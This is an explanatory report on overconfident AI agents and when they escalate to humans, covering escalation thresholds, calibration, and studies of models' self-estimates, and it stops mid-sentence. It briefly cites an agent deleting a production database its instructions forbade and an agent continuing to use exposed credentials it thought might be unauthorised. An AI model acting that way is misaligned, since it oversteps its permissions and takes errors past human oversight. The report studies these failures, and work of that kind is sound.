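# Overconfident AI agents and human oversight: acting without escalation when success is overestimated

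## Agents that decide when to ask a human

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, then reads the results and picks the next step. Somebody may catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent's mistake is often an action it has already taken. It therefore matters how well the agent decides, many times within a task, whether to carry on or to stop and involve a human. An agent that overestimates its chance of success will stop too rarely, and its errors will take effect before anyone has looked at them.

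Suppose a company has told a coding agent to tidy up its customer database, where two columns hold postal addresses. The agent has written a script that merges the columns and deletes the older one, and the script ran without trouble on a test copy. The next command would run it on the live production database that serves customers.

The agent can proceed, meaning that it runs the command without asking anybody. It can escalate: stop and put a question to an engineer, for instance which address to keep where the two columns disagree. Or it can defer, letting the engineer's judgement settle the matter, even if that judgement is to abandon the merge or halt it halfway. Escalating and deferring usually go together, but an agent can ask a question and then ignore the answer, and an agent that never asked can still stop when an engineer tells it to. (Usage in the field is loose. Chen, Hayashi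 and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, use "defer" for abandoning a task that the agent cannot properly complete.)

An agent can decide whether to ask a human without its output showing that it made a choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call already contains this decision, since committing a change means choosing not to ask about it. They split the decision into two parts, either of which an agent can get wrong: its estimate of its chance of being right, and the threshold below which it escalates. The threshold should depend on how much harm an error would do compared with the value of the human's time.

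### Who starts the oversight

The engineer can supervise this agent without waiting for it to ask a question. She can approve each command before it runs, watch the agent work, or interrupt it. These are all forms of human-started oversight. In agent-started oversight, the agent itself decides when to stop and ask.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve every action. Newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than humans interrupted it, and it asked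 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Overconfidence leaves step-by-step approval mostly intact, because the engineer sees the merge script however confident the agent is. In agent-started oversight, the agent asks only when its estimated chance of success is below the threshold. If it overestimates that chance and doesn't ask, the engineer cannot tell from the outside whether it is right or wrongly confident. As users stop approving each step, catching errors depends more on agent-started oversight, which overconfidence disables.

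Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Judging that requires knowing whether Claude asks questions on the tasks it would otherwise get wrong, which a count of questions doesn't measure.

### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

In this invented example, two agents attempt the same ten database tasks with the same results, and each states its probability of success beforehand.

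| Task | Result | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index | Success | 50% | 95% |
| Correct a report query | Success | 50% | 95% |
| Rename an unused column | Success | 50% | 95% |
| Change the backup schedule | Success | 50% | 95% |
| Convert a date format | Failure | 50% | 95% |
| Merge two address columns | Success | 50% | 75% |
| Delete duplicate orders | Failure | 50% | 75% |
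| Archive old records | Failure | 50% | 75% |
| Split the payments table | Failure | 50% | 75% |
| Rewrite the access rules | Failure | 50% | 75% |
| **Average estimate** | 50% succeed | 50% | 85% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 0 points | 35 points |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every task a 50% chance of success and succeeds at half of them. But its estimates don't help it choose which tasks to hand over, because they are all the same. If it escalates tasks with estimates below 70%, it asks about all ten, and if the threshold is 40%, it asks about none.

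Agent A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. The engineer can use Agent A's 50% to predict how often tasks will fail, but not which ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far, in Agent A's case, when it describes a confidence score without any metacognitive sensitivity as entirely uninformative.

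Agent B, by contrast, is overconfident. It succeeds on four in five of the tasks it rates at 95% and one in five of those it rates at 75%. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, here 85% minus 50%, or 35 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and reports 88% average confidence against 79% correct answers across several sets of test questions. With a threshold of 70%, Agent B never asks a human, so all five of its failures happen without human review.

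Agent B's ranking is still useful. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Agent B gives the success a higher estimate than the failure in 16 pairs, the same estimate in 8 and a lower one in 1. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Agent A ties on every pair and scores 0.50, the same as chance.

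An engineer who kept a record of Agent B's work could correct its estimates by reading every 95% as 80% and every 75% as 20%. With the 70% threshold, the agent would then run five tasks, four of them successfully, and ask about the other five, of which four would have failed. In practice, ten tasks are far too few to work out such a correction. No relabelling would fix Agent A's estimates. But someone has to correct Agent B's, because an agent that compares its raw estimates with the threshold would run all ten tasks without asking.

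A single-number summary can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Agent A scores 0.25 and Agent B 0.32, so Agent A gets the better score even though its estimates provide no useful information. After the relabelling, Agent B scores 0.16. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its overall measure of an agent's predictability on the Brier score, but it also reports calibration and discrimination separately, and those are the measures to use for deciding when an agent should ask.

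*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on discrimination for factual questions and finds AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers, and the loss fell below 5% only once AUROC reached 0.95. If agents are similar, even a well-calibrated agent with a strict error limit would have to ask about many tasks that it would have done correctly, which would put pressure on whoever sets the threshold to lower it.

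### Too good and too narrow

Psychologists divide overconfidence further. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the existing research by what its subjects were overconfident about. A student who thinks she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, when she answered three, has overestimated her score. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether or not the estimate is too high. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, although here the students did better than they expected. (Moore and Healy also describe overplacement, an exaggerated belief that one is better than others.)

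On a single right-or-wrong question, as Moore and Healy point out, being too sure of the answer is the same as overestimating one's performance. The same is true when an agent estimates its chance of success on one task. The two errors can be separated when the agent estimates a quantity and gives a range. Suppose the engineer wants to know how long the merge will lock the customer table. An agent that expects two minutes, when such merges typically take ten, has overestimated its performance. Another agent says ten minutes, which is about right on average, but is 90% sure the merge will take between nine and eleven, when real merges take anywhere from four minutes to forty. Its range is far too narrow, and an engineer who relies on it to book a fifteen-minute maintenance window will occasionally have the shop closed for as long as forty minutes. This matters for oversight because the rare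 bad outcome is often the reason to ask a human.

Language models show overprecision too. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues asked models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, each with a range that the model should be 99% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% certainty and 64% when they asked for 99%. The main models tested were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, people do no better, and their 90% ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

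### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is much older than agents. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces it to Chow's 1957 work, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the version based on penalties. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can reject an input instead of categorizing it. Wrong answers and rejections each carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

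*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to decline to predict. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer for this sort of input, perhaps because the input lacks the deciding information. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. The address merge would be ambiguous if nothing in the database showed which column was current, and novel if the company ran a database system that the model had hardly met. The paper also compares ways of building the reject option, including as a separate filter in front of the predictor or as part of the same model. An agent that decides for itself when to ask is closest to the single-model design, where the paper notes that the effects of predicting and rejecting are indistinguishable. An engineer therefore cannot easily inspect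 how the agent decides to ask separately from how it does the task.

It is hard to assign numerical penalties to decisions such as an autopilot's choice to disengage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead uses selective prediction, in which the user sets a tolerable error rate and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit, replying "don't know" to the rest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's top five guesses. The method needs only a confidence score that ranks cases well, because it sets the threshold from labelled examples. This is a rigorous version of the repair for Agent B. The guarantee assumes that new cases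 come from the same source as the labelled ones, which may not hold for an agent working on an unfamiliar company's systems.

Neither approach considers who handles the rejected cases. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that selective classification assumes no expert downstream. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, had put the expert in. Let *s* be 1 when the model passes a case on and 0 when it answers. The loss on each case is then:

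- Rejection learning: (1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × a fixed penalty
- Learning to defer: (1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × human's loss

Only the last term changes, and the new method reduces to the older one when the human does equally well on every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Under the older rule, it should pass such cases to the doctor, but this makes the outcome worse if the doctor is worse at them than the model. Likewise, an agent in real doubt about the address tables might gain nothing by asking an engineer who has never seen them.

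Deciding when to ask a human is more complicated for an agent than for a classifier, which sees its whole case at once. An agent may be twenty commands into a job before it finds out that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore place the decision at the first point when the decisive evidence is available, which may be after a tool call. Some of their test tasks look sound until the agent reads a particular record, so the agent is right to start but should not continue past that point. On a production database, stopping there may itself do damage.

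### Confidence and permission

An agent's estimate of whether an action will work has no bearing on whether the agent is allowed to take it. For example, an agent can be 99% sure that a command will delete the old address column, and be right, without having any authority to delete customer data.

Rabanser and colleagues score compliance with rules separately from the quality of the agent's confidence. One of their motivating cases is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database that its instructions forbade it to delete. In a text on trustworthy agents, Anthropic makes a similar distinction between gaps that an agent can fill by its own research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, such as which address the company would rather keep.

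Agents often stop for reasons that have little to do with doubt about success. Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude Code stops includes offering the user a choice between approaches (35%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and seeking approval before acting (11%). An agent that asked only when its success estimate was low would skip many of these stops. An agent may also recognise a limit on its authority and still not stop. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

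## The rule for acting or escalating, and what an inflated estimate does to it

Apart from questions of permission, deciding whether to ask means comparing two costs. For the agent about to merge two address columns on a live database, asking the engineer first takes some of her time. Going ahead without asking has no cost if the merge is right, but if it is wrong, the company has to repair its customer records. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the cost of asking *c_l*, for labour, and the cost of an unreviewed error *c_w*, for wrong. The probability that the merge succeeds is *p*.

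Escalating costs *c_l* whatever happens. Proceeding costs *c_w* with probability 1 − *p*, which comes to (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*

and rearranging this gives the rule: escalate when

*p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, and the agent should ask about any task with less than a 75% chance of success. At exactly 75%, the two choices cost the same. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the company can count them in either minutes or dollars. If an error costs a hundred times as much as a question, the threshold rises to 0.99.

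This is Chow's rule for classifiers, applied to actions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need an exact probability. If the threshold is 80%, an 88% chance of being right leads to the same decision as a 96% chance. An error in the agent's estimate does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

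The same rule appears in research on exam-style questions, where a model may abstain by replying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error, which makes the threshold for answering *L*/(1 + *L*). Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*. A penalty of 3 therefore corresponds to an agent's error being four times as bad as asking a person a question, and both give a threshold of 75%.

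### If the human can be wrong

The derivation charges the agent *c_l* for a question and nothing more, which assumes that the engineer always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that she is right with probability *h*. Escalating then costs *c_l* + (1 − *h*) × *c_w*, and the rule becomes: escalate when

*p* < *h* − *c_l*/*c_w*

If *h* is 0.9 and an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If the engineer is right only 60% of the time, it falls to 0.35. An agent that is overconfident by ten points and wrongly assumes that a 90%-reliable engineer is infallible could still make every decision correctly, because the two mistakes cancel.

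Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the equivalent result for a small classifier that can pass a case to a larger one. The case should be passed on when the gain in the chance of a correct answer exceeds the penalty for passing it on. They also show that a single fixed threshold on the first model's confidence is good enough if the second decision-maker has the same error rate on every case. The threshold can fail if the second is a specialist who does even worse than the first model on some of the cases passed on, like the doctor in the melanoma example. It also wastes effort by passing on cases that nobody can get right.

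The engineer's reliability may also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the best rule for that case. The comparison has to use her chance of being right at that moment, which can fall when she has too many requests to review. The simple rule is still a sensible starting point, because an engineer who knows her own database is usually a better judge of it than a new agent. But any serious use of the formula should include *h*, which matters more as the stakes rise. With a cost ratio of 100, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.89 if the engineer is right 90% of the time.

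The rule also assumes that somebody knows the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that both costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. An agent working on a database can move within minutes from commands it can undo to commands it can't, and it has to notice the change. If it treats an error as four times as costly as a question when the true figure is a hundred, it uses a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.99. Even if its estimates are perfect, this has the same effect as overestimating its chance of success by 24 points.

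### What a constant bias costs

Suppose the agent always overestimates its probability of success by the same amount, μ. When the true probability is *p*, its estimate is *p* + μ. It escalates when *p* + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as when *p* is below the threshold minus μ. The agent therefore behaves exactly like a well-calibrated agent with a lower threshold, so the engineer cannot tell from its decisions alone whether it overrates itself or cares too little about errors.

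If *c_l* = 1, *c_w* = 4 and μ = 0.2, the threshold should be 0.75, but the agent in effect applies 0.55. On a task with a true success probability of 0.6, the agent estimates 0.8 and proceeds. The expected loss from proceeding is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for asking.

The bias does harm only on tasks with a true probability of success between 0.55 and 0.75, where the agent proceeds but should ask. Below 0.55 it still asks, and above 0.75 it is right to proceed. The expected loss from proceeding is barely higher than from asking when the true probability is just below 0.75, but almost 0.8 higher when it is just above 0.55. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes a similar point about medical risk predictions, where calibration errors matter most for patients near the treatment threshold.

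DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction, but they don't calculate by how much. The figures in the rest of this subsection are this report's own calculations, which use their costs and add the assumption that the true probabilities of success for the agent's tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Under that assumption, a share μ of all tasks falls in the damaged band. The extra cost within it rises steadily from zero at one edge to *c_w* × μ at the other, so it averages half of that. Multiplying the two gives an extra cost per task of

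*c_w* × μ² / 2

For *c_w* = 4 and μ = 0.2, the bias raises the average loss per task by 0.08, from 0.875 to 0.955, counting both questions and errors. The table repeats the calculation for higher stakes and includes an agent that underestimates its chance of success by the same 20 points. Asking about every task would give a loss of 1 throughout.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Unbiased agent | Overconfident by 0.2 | Underconfident by 0.2 |
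|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 2.995 | 1.000 |

At low stakes the bias does little harm, and the overconfident agent's losses are still slightly smaller than those of an agent that always asks. When an error causes 100 times the loss of a question, the overconfident agent's losses are three times as large as the other's. That ratio is not extreme. If a question takes ten minutes of the engineer's time, an error at that ratio takes about 17 hours to fix.

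The last column shows how much more harmful overconfidence is than underconfidence when errors are serious. When the loss from an error is 4, the two do equal harm. When it is 100, the underconfident agent asks about everything, which adds 0.005 to the loss per task, while overconfidence of the same size adds 2. If the engineer doesn't know which way her agent errs, she should assume it is overconfident when the stakes are high.

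When tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an overconfident agent whose bias exceeds *c_l*/*c_w* does worse than one that always asks. This threshold is 25 percentage points when an error costs 4 times as much as asking, and 1 point when it costs 100 times as much.

Real tasks do not spread evenly, and a capable agent succeeds at most of what it tries. This can make matters worse. Suppose that all its tasks have a true probability between 0.8 and 1. With errors at 4, the bias then does no harm at all, because every task is above the threshold anyway. With errors at 100, the agent should ask about 95% of its tasks and, with the same 20-point bias, asks about none. Its cost per task goes from 0.975 to 10, a much bigger jump than for the weaker agent, which at least still asked about its hopeless tasks. (An estimate cannot exceed 100%, so the full 20 points won't fit on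 top of a true 95%, but the agent proceeds just the same.)

A constant bias is the simplest kind of error, and an agent without one can still decide badly, as Agent A did. For an agent that decides repeatedly while it works, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves a bound on the excess loss that depends on how well calibrated the agent's running estimate is.

### A check that needs no estimates

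Whatever the distribution of tasks, the engineer can check whether her agent does better than one that always asks. It does exactly when its success rate on the tasks it did without asking exceeds the threshold for proceeding. This test comes from medicine, where a doctor treats the patients whose predicted risk is above some threshold. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that following the predictions beats treating nobody exactly when the actual rate of illness among the treated patients exceeds that threshold. The same algebra applies to an agent, with "proceed" in place of "treat" and "success" in place of "illness".

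In the evenly spread example, when the penalty for an error is 4, the biased agent proceeds on every task with a true probability of success above 0.55. It succeeds at 77.5% of them, just over the required 75%. When the penalty is 100, it proceeds on every task above 0.79 and succeeds at 89.5%, far below the required 99%. Hoessly likewise notes that, at high thresholds, overestimation is more likely to make a model worse than treating nobody.

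The check uses only a log of results, so the agent never has to state its confidence. But when the stakes are high, the log must be long. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, the engineer would need to see it succeed at about 300 tasks in a row that it did without asking. Some failures may also take months to surface. A company that wants to run an agent unsupervised on its most dangerous commands is unlikely to have that record when it makes the decision.

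### Thresholds that models apply without being told the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models decide whether to act or escalate. They tested a smaller model and a larger or newer one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from records of human decisions. The model had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, used as a side test, contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the models escalated at least 68% of them.

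Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. In most runs, the researchers also supplied an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, they could see how often a model escalated at each level, separately from its opinion of its own abilities.

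All eight models escalated less as the supplied accuracy rose, but the accuracy they required before acting on their own varied widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below adds the cost ratio that would make each threshold correct under the rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
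|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line never falls to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Nobody had told the models how bad an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, expecting a better version of the same model, would get an agent that goes ahead in many cases where the old one escalated. Size did not predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family.

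To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and measured how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the figure and when the supplied figure is 90%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy is 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

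This is decent evidence that overconfidence is common, but poor evidence that it is universal. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated themselves in most conditions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the average hid an estimate 38 points too low in one loan condition and another 27 points too high in a toxic-comment condition. The method also infers estimates from behaviour, which works only if escalation rates move in one direction as accuracy rises. Several curves went up and down, so one escalation rate could match more than one level of accuracy. And the tests used single yes-or-no predictions with an imaginary human to escalate to, which is very different from an agent twenty commands into a job.

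Mixtral 8x7B had the most inflated self-estimate, 97%, but was also one of the two most cautious models. The decision to act depends on the gap between the estimate and the threshold, and Mixtral's threshold was over 100%. Subtracting its bias of roughly 20 points leaves an effective threshold of about 80% or more, which is stricter than a cost ratio of 4 requires. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was nearly accurate on average, yet it acted when its chance of success was little better than 50%. Correcting Mixtral's overconfidence without changing its threshold would make it escalate even more often. A company that then lowered the threshold so that the model would act more often would have to measure both its overconfidence and its threshold again.

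### Telling a model what an error costs

The obvious remedy for a bad threshold is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They then counted how often the models made the choice with the lower expected cost, which is to answer when the supplied accuracy is above 75% and escalate when it is below. They also tried letting the models reason for longer before answering.

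| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs barely improved its decisions unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its decisions were no better. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight, although it had been given the relevant accuracy.

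Research on abstention finds the same weakness on a larger scale. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100 on three sets of test questions, and the models still answered nearly everything. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even at a penalty of 100, while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored worse than a model that never answers. These were the leading models of late 2025, and their successors may do better.

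An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate the effect of a badly applied threshold from that of an inflated estimate. A program applied the rule to each model's stated confidence, overriding the model's own choice to answer or abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score at high penalties from −0.517 to −0.169, on a scale where never answering scores 0. All ten models improved but still scored below 0. Since the program applied the threshold perfectly, the remaining loss came from overconfidence, as the answers that passed the threshold were right less often than it required. An external rule is therefore well worth having, but it does not correct inflated confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, about two thirds of the loss came from ignoring the penalty and the other third from inflated confidence.

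The wording of the incentive also matters in ways the formula doesn't predict. In an experiment with GPT-5 mini, *I-CALM* (2026) offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes the threshold 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves the threshold to 99.4%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 42% to 43%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered that share to 29%, even though the model would then have scored highest by never answering. An instruction that presents asking as valuable may therefore work better than one that emphasizes the penalty for mistakes, but these studies didn't test this on agents.

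An agent that asks often may still be ignoring the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models a threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. If the engineer adds a similar line and her agent starts asking about everything, the agent is responding to the line but may not be weighing costs. To find out whether it is, she has to change the costs and see whether its decisions change.

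### Training a model to apply the rule

Training can build a penalty for wrong answers into the model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions. At a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained on 34% of problems. But they needed a separate model for each penalty. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly. This is a drawback for agents, because one command may be far more dangerous than the last and should carry a larger penalty.

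DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report a much better result from training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The examples covered three of the four main data sets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost at least 98.3% of the time on every test and 100% of the time on most, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

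The prompt supplied the accuracy figure, so this result doesn't solve the whole problem. The model had learned to do a short calculation with two given numbers. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%, and these estimates were systematically too high.

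Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. The threshold is 50% at a cost ratio of 2 and 87.5% at a cost ratio of 8, so a model that invents any figure between 75% and 85% will always proceed at a ratio of 2 and always escalate at a ratio of 8. Each policy is right for most tasks at its ratio. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 75% and the decision depends on how likely the particular prediction is to be right. The score at that ratio was between 48% and 68%.

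Moon tried similar training without supplying an accuracy figure, and the results were much worse. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, using the model's own recalibrated confidence to set the targets, and then tested it on thresholds not used in training. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training on four thresholds corrected this, but when asked to keep replies short, the model still answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. The same method worked better on a Qwen model, in a single run, so the failure is not general. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained their model to write out its reasoning, and the two studies differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap is due to the supplied figure.

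The drop from 100% to 84% within one model is cleaner evidence, because only the figure changed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that in real use a tool could supply the figure. That is plausible for loan applications, where a lender can count thousands of past decisions. For a one-off merge of two address columns, there are no past cases to count, so the agent has to estimate the figure itself.

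## How far agents overestimate their success before, during and after a task

Researchers have measured agents' estimates of their own success mostly on programming tasks, where hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeded. With few exceptions, the estimates are too high, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. On hard programming tasks, the estimates barely help to tell an agent's successes from its failures.

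### Estimates before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. Before trying a task, the model had to estimate the probability that it would solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate runs.

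Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Only the Claude models got better at this as their ability rose, and most of them still did it less well than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before answering, so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. The estimates are therefore snap judgements, and an agent with time to think might do better.

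Newer models have the same bias on longer tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three models on jobs such as configuring a system or repairing code by typing commands in a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. It also attempted every task 32 times, which measures its real chance much better than a single attempt would. The table shows approximate averages for two sets of tasks.

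| Model | Easier set: success | Easier set: estimate | Harder set: success | Harder set: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

All three lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by slightly less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2, a large model and one of the strongest with open weights, was the least overconfident, by 13 to 15 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

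Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. On the easier set, this training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average estimate of success by about 3. Overconfidence, the gap between estimated and actual success, fell from 38 points to 22, mostly because the model succeeded more often. A company whose agent becomes less overconfident in a new version should check whether the agent's success rate rose or its estimates fell.

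The gap between predicted and actual success is much wider in research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

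Part of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. A model that selects problems it thinks it can solve will disproportionately select those whose difficulty it has underestimated, even if it judges problems quite well in general. But the same selection occurs when an agent picks its own tasks.

The model's estimates were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how often it would succeed. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.71, though this is based on only nine successes. The model settled 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least a 70% chance of success, and 3 of the other 61. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to give the model first. But an agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would have gone ahead on 26 problems and failed on 20 of them.

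### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues studied how models use such estimates. Each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each offer was a programming task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. Declining an offer cost nothing. The model could see earlier offers and their results, and the researchers told it in the prompt to learn from its failures.

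The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so that each offer had a 50% chance of being solvable. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. (Two models released later used a slightly modified set.) Compared with success, declining loses $1 and failing loses $2, so the profit-maximizing threshold is 50%. The average profit per offer is

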